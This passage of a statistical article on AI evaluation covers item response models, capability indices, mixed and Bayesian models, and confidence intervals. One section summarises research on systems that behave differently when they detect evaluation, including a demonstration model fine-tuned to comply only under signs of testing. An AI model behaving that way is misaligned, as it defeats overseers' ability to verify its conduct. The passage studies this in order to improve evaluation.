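P(system s passes task i) = σ(aᵢ(θₛ − dᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θₛ is the ability, dᵢ the difficulty and aᵢ the slope. The probabilities stay the same if we add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every slope. They also stay the same if we reverse the signs of all three, although the system with the highest ability is then the one that fails most. The data therefore cannot determine the location, scale or sign, so the analyst has to fix them by convention.

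The research organization Epoch AI uses this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with whole benchmarks instead of tasks and average scores instead of passes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the location by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to 0. They also set its slope to 1, which fixes the scale and, because the slope is positive, the sign.

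Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives different constraints for the current index. The difficulties add up to zero, the slopes multiply to 1, and every slope is positive. A final rescaling puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no margin of error only because they define the scale. Every other model's margin is the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

Changing the constraints changes the capability values but not the ratios of the differences between them. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. o1-mini is therefore 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it would be on any other scale for the same fit. By contrast, a growth rate of "0.55 units a year" can't be interpreted without a definition of the unit.

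Epoch AI's *FAQ* likewise calls absolute values meaningless on their own, but adds that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This holds only if the logistic curve is right. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, an analyst could stretch part of the capability scale and adjust the curves to match without changing any predicted score. This would preserve the ranking but make equal gaps unequal. Claims that progress has sped up therefore depend on the shape of the curve as well as on the scores.

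### Why systems and benchmarks must overlap

If two groups of systems take entirely different benchmarks, each group has its own free location and scale, and nobody can compare abilities between them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links 41 benchmarks through models that have taken more than one of them. How much overlap the model needs is easiest to see in a small example:

| System | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
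|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | – | 50% |
| 4 | – | 73% |

If the old benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, systems 1 and 2 have abilities of 0 and 1. Only system 2 was run on both benchmarks. Comparing its score on the new benchmark with those of systems 3 and 4 shows that they are more able, but not by how much. If the new benchmark's slope is 1, their abilities are 2 and 3. If the slope is 0.5, their abilities are 3 and 5. Both versions fit every score perfectly, because a single shared system links the locations of the two benchmarks but does not determine the new one's scale.

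A second shared system fixes the scale. If system 3 also takes the old benchmark and scores 88%, its ability must be 2, so the new slope is 1 and system 4 has an ability of 3. But the link would be weak if system 3 scored close to 100%. On the old benchmark, a score of 98% implies an ability of 3.9 and a score of 99.5% implies 5.3, so a handful of faulty questions could greatly change the estimate of system 3's ability.

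New benchmarks that almost every model fails have the same weakness at the low end of the score range. If a model scores 2%, its ability is below the benchmark's difficulty by 3.9 divided by the slope, so a steep slope with a nearby difficulty fits about as well as a shallow slope with a distant one. Ho and colleagues report much wider uncertainty for the difficulties of such benchmarks and think they probably overestimated them. They also excluded models with three or fewer benchmark scores. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about a model's ability.

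Adding more capabilities makes the problem worse. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaced the single capability with four and added human groups, from average people to committees of experts. With several capabilities, an analyst can mix them into new ones and adjust the benchmarks' weights so that the predictions stay the same. Requiring positive weights, as the lab did, rules out many of these mixtures but not necessarily all. Only 6% of the cells in the lab's table of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and repeated fits found different sets of capabilities.

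The lab then added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, but four runs placed the human groups differently from the other six while fitting the scores equally well. The best AI models have probably passed average humans on abstract puzzles in the majority solution, but are still below them in the other. The six-to-four split doesn't show how likely each solution is to be correct, because a run of this kind often stays near the first good solution it finds.

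### A proof of identifiability

For some models, researchers can prove that the constraints are sufficient. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, proved this for a model that uses both a system's answers and the length of its written reasoning. System i answers question j correctly with probability Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. The logarithm of the reasoning length follows a normal distribution with mean ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ, where τᵢ is the system's "speed", so a faster system writes less. Ability θ and speed τ follow a joint normal distribution with means 0, variances 1 and correlation ρ.

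Xu and colleagues prove that the question parameters and ρ are identifiable if at least three questions have a non-zero aⱼ, at least three have a non-zero φⱼ, and the aⱼ and the φⱼ each have a positive sum. The fixed means and variances determine the location and scale, and the positive sums determine the sign.

Three questions are enough for a reason that goes back to factor analysis. Imagine a hidden score for each question, made up of ability and independent noise, with the system answering correctly when the score is above a threshold. The correlation between the hidden scores on two questions is the product of two numbers, one per question, which measure how strongly each question depends on ability. Call them λ₁ and λ₂. Two questions give one equation with two unknowns. A third gives three correlations, r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃, and then

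λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃.

With correlations of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56, for example, λ₁² is 0.36, so λ₁ is 0.6 or −0.6. Only the sign remains open.

It may seem odd that one run per question is enough here, when one run per task could not distinguish the two cases at the start of this section. The item response model gains its extra information by assuming that systems with the same ability have the same chance on a given question. Suppose instead that each system finds some questions unusually easy or hard for reasons of its own, and that this adds a normal random term with variance v inside Φ. The chance of a correct answer in a single run, averaged over the random term, is then

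Φ((aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)/√(1 + v)).

A model without this term but with smaller values of a and b gives exactly the same probabilities, so single runs cannot determine v. Where the average success rate is 50%, pass@2 is 0.75 if v = 0, 0.67 if v = 1, and approaches 0.50 as v grows. Analysts therefore still need repeated runs to predict repeated attempts with an item response model.

### Limits that more data of the same kind cannot remove

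Some evaluations test whether a system uses a piece of information by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, work out how many different changes such a test needs. Their example is a model that watches a video of a falling droplet and reports its speed. The answer should depend on three inputs: the distance moved in pixels, v₁, the scale shown by a ruler in the picture, v₂, and the frame rate stated in the prompt, v₃. They assume that the reported speed has the form

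constant × v₁^g₁ × v₂^g₂ × v₃^g₃.

An exponent of 0 means that the model ignores that input, and a correct method has all three exponents equal to 1. If the evaluator multiplies the inputs by factors f₁, f₂ and f₃, the logarithm of the change in the answer is

g₁ log f₁ + g₂ log f₂ + g₃ log f₃.

Each kind of change therefore gives one row of a design matrix, as each kind of run did in the hardware example. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that the results determine all the exponents only if the matrix's rank equals the number of inputs. If the rank is lower, the possible solutions form a line or plane, and all of them fit equally well.

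Relabelling the ruler changes only v₂, so it cannot distinguish a model that tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler from one that always gives the same answer. Resizing the whole picture separates these two because it changes the distance in pixels. Resizing alone cannot distinguish a correct method from a constant answer, because the ruler changes size too and the correct method still gives the same speed. Identifying the use of the frame rate takes a third test. A larger change to the ruler's labels only makes the same row of the matrix longer, so it can reduce the effect of noise on the exponent for the ruler but cannot replace a different kind of change.

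The theorem covers only systems that follow the assumed formula. When Khanbayov and colleagues ran all three kinds of change on one model, two relabellings of the ruler implied exponents of opposite sign, so no single exponent fits. Their theorem is therefore more useful for designing tests than for describing that model.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes a broader argument about whether tests can show that a system is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in every situation. Its theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that the system can react to clues that it is being evaluated, and that at least two possible systems behave identically in all the evaluated situations but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the evaluation cannot tell those systems apart.

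The proof is short because it relies mostly on the third assumption. Systems that give the same probabilities in every evaluated situation must produce the same distribution of results. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. As a demonstration, he fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2-3B to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. This shows that such systems can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

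One reply is to vary the test conditions and make them harder to distinguish from real use. Santos-Grueiro bounds how much this can help. Let I be the information, in natural-log units, that the system's observations give about whether it is in an evaluation. If evaluation and real use are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I). Suppose the only clue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 55% of the time in both settings. Then I is 0.005, and an action can be at most 10 percentage points more common in real use. If the signal is right 75% of the time, the limit is 51 points, which is little reassurance. Evaluators also can't measure I directly. Training a classifier to tell the two settings apart gives only a lower limit on I, because the system may notice something the classifier missed.

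Evidence from inside the model might also separate systems that behave identically in tests. Santos-Grueiro accepts this in principle, but considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects reliable good behaviour rather than a shortcut that works only under evaluation. Until that is solved, forecasting behaviour in real use requires assuming that evaluation and real use are alike in the ways that matter, much as forecasting pass@20 from five repeats requires assuming a distribution. Failures are easier to interpret, since one harmful action in a test disproves a claim that the system never takes it.

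### Practical checks

Few models come with a proof that the data can determine their parameters, but analysts can test any model by simulation. They choose realistic parameter values, generate artificial results with the same tasks, repeats and missing cells as the real evaluation, fit the model to those results, and check whether the estimates match the chosen values. Xu and colleagues did this with 50 questions and 100, 200 or 500 systems, repeating each case 200 times, and found that errors in the estimated question parameters shrank as the number of systems grew.

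Simulation can also show how often a method detects an effect that isn't there. Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated histories with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. On the real data, they estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just under their threshold of 2. Given the false positive rate, that estimate is weak evidence of an acceleration without support from other measurements.

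A profile likelihood shows how well the data determine one parameter. The analyst fixes that parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots how well the model fits. A flat curve means that the data don't determine the parameter. For the run-to-run variance W, with two runs of each task, the curve has a simple formula. If the two runs disagree on x of n tasks, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

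x log(2W) + (n − x) log(1 − 2W).

The values of W whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak form an approximate 95% interval. Suppose an evaluator runs three tasks twice each, and one passes both times, one fails both times, and one passes once and fails once. The interval runs from 0.01 to 0.25, the largest value W can take. With 100 tasks and 19 disagreements, about the number expected in the running example, it runs from 0.06 to 0.14. With one run per task, there are no disagreements to count, so the log-likelihood is the same for every value of W compatible with the mean score.

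A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior distribution for each parameter, so the analyst can compare each prior with the resulting posterior. A posterior narrower than the prior doesn't prove that the data determined the parameter. In the earlier example of two systems that differed in hardware and prompt, suppose each of the three effects has a normal prior with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if unlimited runs establish that the effects add up to exactly 8 points, the posterior for the system effect has a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 4.1. Doubling the prior standard deviation to 10 doubles the posterior standard deviation to 8.2. If the posterior widens with the prior like this however many runs there are, the data can't determine the parameter. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found such a case in its four-axis index, where the positions of recent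 models on older question-answering tests came from the prior, and it left that axis out of its forecasts.

An analyst can easily check an item response model by changing the constraint, fixing a different benchmark's difficulty and slope. The abilities should change, but the predicted scores and the ratios between gaps in ability should not. If those change too, either the fitting program has stopped too early or something other than the data is influencing the estimates. For example, Ho and colleagues' fit penalised large parameter values, and such a penalty can favour different solutions when the scale changes.

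A model that passes a test of predictive accuracy can still be the wrong model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, demonstrated this with human similarity judgements rather than AI evaluation runs. People had looked at three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan adjusted 20 computer-vision models to predict these choices, then used each adjusted model to generate artificial choices. They fitted all 20 models to each set of artificial choices and checked whether the model that had generated the set predicted new choices best.

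With thousands of artificial choices, the true model ranked first less than 20% of the time, and even with 4.2 million it did so less than 80% of the time. Giving every model the same number of adjustable parameters didn't help. Less flexible adjustments made the true model easier to recover but made the models worse at predicting the human choices. These percentages apply to that set of models and that task, so they don't show how often an analyst of AI evaluations would choose the wrong model. The trade-off matters most to an analyst who wants to interpret the parameters, for instance to tell whether the system or the prompt caused an improvement. If the aim is only to forecast more runs under the same conditions, two models that predict equally well are equally useful.

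Avitan and Golan recommend collecting data on which the competing models disagree. In the confounded example, that means running system B on hardware 1 with prompt 1. If the system caused the whole 8-point gain, B should still score 68%, and if the hardware or prompt caused it, B should score 60%.

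## Fitting mixed models, item response models and Bayesian models

The plain average is often enough. If one system attempted every task the same number of times and the evaluator wants only its mean score, the average of the task pass rates is unbiased whatever the distribution of success probabilities. In the example with 100 tasks and 5 repeats of each, the standard error of this average is 1.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.0 points for generalized accuracy.

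A statistical model is useful when the data are uneven, for example because some systems have no results on the hardest tasks, or when several factors vary at once. An analyst also needs one to predict the result on a particular task from a few repeats.

### Intervals for small evaluations

With few tasks, the average is still a good estimate, but the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side can fail. If a system passes 18 of 20 tasks, run once each, the interval goes from 77% to 103%. If it passes all 20, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

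Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Intervals from clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions, were also too narrow when data were scarce.

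They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval for an observed pass rate p̂ on n tasks, with z = 1.96, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval is 70% to 97% for 18 passes out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. The alternative is a Bayesian interval. If every accuracy is assumed equally likely before the evaluation, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the Clopper–Pearson interval because it is wider than necessary.

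The main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. The Wilson interval did well without this advantage.

Neither method corrects the mistake of treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent. A Wilson interval for 300 passes in 500 attempts runs from 56% to 64%, but the attempts cover only 100 tasks, and the interval for generalized accuracy should be 52% to 68%.

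### A logistic mixed model

Suppose several systems attempt the same tasks under several prompts. Let pₛᵢⱼ be the probability that system s passes task i with prompt j. A logistic mixed model is

log(pₛᵢⱼ / (1 − pₛᵢⱼ)) = β + αₛ + vᵢ + uⱼ,

vᵢ ~ Normal(0, σᵥ²), uⱼ ~ Normal(0, σᵤ²).

The left-hand side is the log odds of success. Working in log odds keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, and the same effect changes a probability less when that probability is near 0 or 1. For example, adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability from 60% to 80%, but from 95% to only 98%.

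On the right, β is the log odds for a reference system on an average task with an average prompt. The system effect αₛ is the difference between system s and the reference. It is a fixed effect, so each system has its own value and there is no assumption about how the values are distributed. The task effect vᵢ is positive for easy tasks and negative for hard ones, and the prompt effect uⱼ works the same way. Each of these two is a random effect, modelled as a draw from a wider population whose variance is also estimated. An analyst who thinks some systems do unusually well on particular tasks can add a random effect for each pair of system and task.

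The sum β + αₛ is the log-odds that system s passes an average task, and it is easy to misread as a measure of the system's average performance over all tasks. If the sum is 1 and the task effects have a standard deviation of 2, the system passes an average task with probability 73%. Its average probability over all tasks is only about 65%, because a hard task lowers the probability by more than an equally easy one raises it. Generalized accuracy is the average over all tasks, so the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over the distribution of task effects.

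### Partial pooling

Random effects change the estimates for individual tasks by combining each task's own results with those of the other tasks. Suppose a system passes a task in both of two repeats, and its mean pass rate across all tasks is 60%. Partial pooling puts the estimate for that task between 60% and 100%, with more weight on the task's own results when there are more of them.

If μ is the overall mean, B the between-task variance, W the run-to-run variance and T the number of repeats, the best linear compromise is

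estimate = μ + [B/(B + W/T)] × (observed rate − μ).

In the running example B is 0.144 and W is 0.096, which gives these estimates:

| Repeats | Weight on the task's own results | Estimate if all pass | Estimate if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 84% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 90% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 95% | 7% |

In the example, about 40 of the 100 tasks would pass all five repeats, and their true probabilities average 95%, which matches the pooled estimate. About 20 would fail all five, and their true probabilities average 10%, so the pooled estimate of 7% is a little low but closer than the raw pass rate of zero. Pooling matters most when there are few repeats. It reduces the typical error of a task's estimate from 31 to 24 percentage points with one run per task, but only from 13.9 to 13.0 with five.

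These are averages, and pooling can make the estimate for a particular task worse. The 30 tasks that the system always passes get estimates of 95% instead of 100%. A task with a broken grader, which no system can pass, gets an estimate above zero because the other tasks are easier. An analyst should therefore look at the raw pass rates too.

The logistic mixed model pools estimates on the log-odds scale. This pooling has no simple formula, but it moves estimates in the same direction. Stan, a program for Bayesian modelling, has a guide to repeated binary trials that fits one pooled model with a beta distribution for the probabilities and another with a normal distribution for the log odds.

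### What NIST gained from a mixed model

Keller and colleagues tested mixed models on the results of 22 language models from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond; BIG-Bench Hard, which collects varied reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which has exam questions in many languages. NIST's February 2026 summary, *New Report*, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. The simple average method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The "regression-free" method calculates the variances directly from several trials per question. The third method is the mixed model.

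The simple average, the regression-free method and the mixed model gave similar accuracy estimates. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average had much wider intervals than the regression-free method, because it counts differences between questions as uncertainty even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the simple average had the widest intervals and the mixed model had the narrowest. In the running example, the simple average also has wider intervals than the regression-free method.

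The mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumptions, and NIST claims it only for models that are "well specified". The standard version assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale and that task effects follow a normal distribution. The running example violates the second assumption, because a task that always passes would need an infinite effect. A narrower interval is therefore an improvement only if the analyst has checked that the fitted model reproduces the data.

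A mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimates. Either the questions that are hard for the models differ from those that are hard for people, or the labels are poor.

NIST also used the model to separate the variance between questions from the variance between runs of the same question. The language models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. Results on the table task varied more from question to question and less from run to run. With pass-or-fail scoring, the average score fixes the sum of the two variances, so if two tasks have the same average, the one with more variance between questions must have less between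 runs.

### HiBayES and the contribution of the prior

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for nested data, in which repeats belong to tasks, tasks to subdomains such as a single benchmark, and subdomains to domains such as coding. Each level has its own partial pooling, so the estimate for a domain with few results also draws on results from the others.

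Their first example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. In simplified form, the model for domain j is

passesⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ),

log odds of pⱼ ~ Normal(m, σ²), σ ~ HalfNormal(0.1).

The prior for σ, the spread between domains, is HalfNormal(0.1), the positive half of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The model estimated 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

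The overall score lay midway between the two domain scores, 47% and 84%. Luettgau and colleagues contrast it with the average over all questions, about 78%, which they say overestimates overall performance because most of the questions test reasoning. But the two figures are different estimands, because the average over questions weights each question equally and the overall score weights each domain equally. Anyone who prefers to weight domains equally can average the two domain scores by hand. The Bayesian model adds an interval around the overall score, but two domains provide very little information about how much domains in general differ, so that part of the uncertainty depends heavily on the prior.

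None of the paper's examples tests its most attractive claim, that the method gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Its "low data" case has about 10 repeats of each task per model, but 165 tasks and 11,650 observations in total. The paper also doesn't compare its estimates with a known true value, which Bowyer and colleagues do in their simulations.

With only 20 results per domain, the analyst's choice of prior would affect the coding and reasoning model's estimates more than the data would. The model's prior on σ has a scale of 0.1, which gives a 95% chance that σ is below 0.2, or about 5 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Suppose one domain had 9 passes out of 20 and the other had 17. The observed gap would be 40 points, but the model's estimate of the gap would be only about 2. If the prior had a scale of 1, the estimate would be more than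 25 points.

This prior gives less than a one-in-a-million chance of a gap as large as the 37 points Luettgau and colleagues found, although they describe these priors as mildly informative. Thousands of results were enough to override it. They recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior alone to see whether they look reasonable, and such a check would have exposed the problem.

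A strong prior can be justified. If twenty earlier evaluations showed that a system's scores on similar domains rarely differ by more than 5 points, an analyst should use that knowledge, and a few new results should not overturn it. A Bayesian model makes this assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. When data are scarce, the analyst should also fit the model with a much wider prior and report both results.

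HiBayES also treats two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which can mislead. Suppose the interval for system A's accuracy is 58% to 62%, and the interval for system B, which was tested on few tasks, is 40% to 80%. Under this rule they would count as equivalent, although B could be 15 points better. It is safer to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference in accuracy, and to claim equivalence only if nearly all of that distribution lies within a margin chosen in advance.

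The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. According to the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page, the method found no meaningful differences where conventional t-tests found significant ones. But the paper reports that both methods found differences on a data-science benchmark, with intervals of 34% to 40% and 47% to 53%, and on a set of yes-or-no questions, with intervals of 75% to 78% and 80% to 83%.

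### Overdispersion and the beta-binomial model

Repeated results are overdispersed when they vary more than independent draws with the modelled probability would. Suppose an analyst's model gives every task in the running example the same success probability, 0.6. The table compares the numbers of passes per task predicted by this binomial model with those the true probabilities would produce on average.

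| Passes in 5 repeats | Binomial model | True probabilities | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 task | 20 | 21 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 35 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 26 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 40 |

The binomial model predicts 9 tasks with the same result in all five repeats, when there should be about 60. The beta-binomial model does much better by letting each task have its own probability:

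pᵢ ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ), passesᵢ ~ Binomial(T, pᵢ).

Here μ is the mean and φ controls how alike the tasks are. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1/(1 + φ), so the example's value of 0.6 requires φ = 0.67. With a φ this low, the beta distribution is U-shaped, with most tasks near 0 or 1. The variance of the number of passes is

Tμ(1 − μ) × (1 + (T − 1) × ICC),

which is 4.08 in the example, compared with 1.2 for the binomial model. The ratio of 3.4 is the factor by which the pooled variance was too small.

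Luettgau and colleagues found this U shape when they ran four AI models on the 165 GAIA tasks at different levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks were passed every time or failed every time. They compared statistical models by WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data and penalizes it for the flexibility it uses. The beta-binomial model fitted better than a binomial model that also had task effects, probably because it let each combination of system, task and reasoning level have its own probability of success.

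They also conclude from WAIC that reasoning effort affects success. But they emphasize a comparison between a beta-binomial model with reasoning effort and a binomial model without it, so the models also differ in their distribution. A cleaner test would change only the reasoning term. The estimated effects provide better evidence. They were clearly positive for o3-mini at every difficulty and for o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

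A beta-binomial model describes extra variation but doesn't identify its cause, which could be a bad server session rather than a hard task. Bowyer and colleagues use the same kind of model for groups of related questions, where the beta distribution describes differences between groups.

### One and two parameters per task

Item response models are close relatives of the logistic mixed model. The two-parameter version, σ(aᵢ(θₛ − dᵢ)) with σ the logistic function, is the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, sets every slope aᵢ to 1:

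P(system s passes task i) = σ(θₛ − dᵢ).

This is the mixed model above without the prompt effect. The ability θₛ is β + αₛ and the difficulty dᵢ is −vᵢ.

In the one-parameter model, a system's answers affect its estimated ability only through the number of passes. Two systems that each pass 60 of the same 100 tasks get the same ability estimate, whichever tasks they passed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* treats this as one of the model's main attractions. The two-parameter model instead adds up the slopes of the passed tasks, so a pass counts for more on a task that better separates strong systems from weak ones. This uses more information, but the slopes are hard to estimate from a few dozen systems.

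CAISI, a centre within the US government's NIST, fitted the simpler, one-parameter model to results from 35 AI models on 15 benchmarks for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It chose the one-parameter model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by 10, so a 100-point lead multiplies them by 1.78, which would turn a 60% chance into 73%. CAISI put the overall ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, close to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. It also used the fitted model to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 32% on a set of hacking challenges, based on results from a subset of them.

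The assumption that each model has a single ability is strong, and CAISI's own results do not fit it well. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Verified and GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap of 0.8 in log odds. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, so the same gap there would put Opus 4.8 at roughly 96%, but it scored 90.9%. Sampling error and faulty questions may explain part of this discrepancy. CAISI fitted a separate statistical model for hacking ability, in which GLM-5.2 came out level with Opus 4.6, a later model than GPT-5.2.

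A benchmark may not measure the ability its label suggests. The research institute Ai2 estimated two abilities, general reasoning and safety, for 100 open-weight models. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect a model's reasoning more than its safety.

### Outcomes between 0 and 1

The equations above describe single passes and failures. If a system passes a task K times in R repeats, the contribution to the log-likelihood becomes

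K log P + (R − K) log(1 − P),

where P is the predicted probability. A result of 3 out of 5 and a result of 60 out of 100 have the same pass rate, but the second counts for twenty times as much. Analysts should therefore keep the counts and not just the rates.

Some evaluations record the probability q that the language model gave to the correct answer, with no sampling at all. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use

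q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P).

This has the same form but isn't a true likelihood, because q is not a count of passes. The method, called quasi-maximum likelihood, still gives sound estimates in large samples if P is the correct expected value of q. The standard errors would be wrong if they assumed pass-or-fail variance, so they are calculated from the observed variation instead.

Probabilities vary less than single passes and failures, so they give more precise estimates of task difficulties and slopes. In simulations with 100 tasks, adding 50 systems with recorded probabilities to 100 systems with pass-or-fail results improved the task estimates slightly more than adding another 100 systems with pass-or-fail results. When systems with pass-or-fail results were instead added to a group with recorded probabilities, the estimates at first got worse, because the method gives precise and noisy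 observations equal weight.

Combining the two kinds of data also requires that they measure the same thing. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard with pass-or-fail results from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, on the exam questions of MMLU. For the 22 models in both, the HELM results tended to give higher ability estimates. HELM ran the models at temperature 0, which usually turns a 60% probability for the right answer into a certain pass. When they counted each model's most probable option as its answer, the leaderboard's accuracy came much closer to HELM's.

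Estimating a task's slope requires many different systems, because the slope describes how success changes from weaker to stronger systems. Repeated runs make the estimated pass rates of one system more precise, but they don't replace additional systems.

### Separating ability from benchmark and contributor

Public leaderboards add another difficulty, because many entries are modified copies of the same few models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered six benchmarks. It first fitted a mixed model to the scores, with random effects for the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the entry, the architecture, the type of post-training, and their combinations.

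The benchmark accounted for 43% of the variance, the contributor for about 9%, the architecture for 4% and the type of post-training for 2%. The benchmark variance is mostly due to some benchmarks being harder than others, which doesn't affect a ranking if every model is tested on all of them. Contributor effects include differences in training data, computing power and documentation that the leaderboard doesn't record, so they don't measure the contributors' skill.

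Their second model gives each language model a general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark:

P(model i passes question j) = σ(aⱼ₀θᵢ₀ + aⱼₖθᵢₖ − bⱼ).

Here θᵢ₀ is the general ability shared across benchmarks, θᵢₖ is the ability specific to benchmark k, and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. A regression then relates these abilities to the model's size and post-training, with a random effect for the contributor.

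In a simpler comparison on held-out answers, a version with only a general ability had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 90% of the time. Adding the benchmark-specific abilities raised the AUC to 0.95. A version with six unrelated abilities and no general one also reached 0.95, so the general ability is more useful for interpretation than for prediction.

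Hardy and colleagues then ranked the language models by general ability, after adjusting for the other factors. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% did. They attribute the changes to noise in the leaderboard. Part of the reason may be that the leading models had similar scores, so small adjustments could reorder them. The new ranking also leaves out skill specific to one benchmark, and the adjustment for contributors can remove real differences in how well people trained their models. The two rankings therefore measure different things, and the new one is not necessarily more accurate.

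Even in the best-fitting item response models, answers to some pairs of questions were still correlated after accounting for ability. These models assume no such correlation, and when that assumption fails, the margins of error on ability are too small.

### Choosing a model

More elaborate models need more checking. In each case the analyst can simulate new results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones.

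| Data | Suitable model | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, equal repeats, several hundred tasks | Average of task pass rates | Tasks are independent | Related tasks pass or fail together |
| One system, few tasks, one run each | Wilson or beta interval | Tasks are independent | Related tasks pass or fail together |
| Several systems and prompts, uneven runs | Logistic mixed model | Effects add up on the log-odds scale | Some combinations score far from their predictions |
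| Repeats that mostly all pass or all fail | Beta-binomial model | One beta distribution describes the tasks | Wrong number of tasks with mixed results |
| Many systems, with some tasks missing for each | Item response model | One ability explains the results | Rankings differ between subjects by more than chance |
| Few results in each of several groups | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Groups are as similar as the prior implies | Estimates move when the prior is wider |

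## Predicting rare behaviour and the results of many attempts

Some forecasts concern events that may never occur during the evaluation. Suppose a system passes a very hard task with probability 0.01. Ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), and the task will then look impossible. Yet the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is only about 0.004%. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful answer that a system gives once in 100 attempts.

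### What zero events rule out

If an event has probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small p,

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

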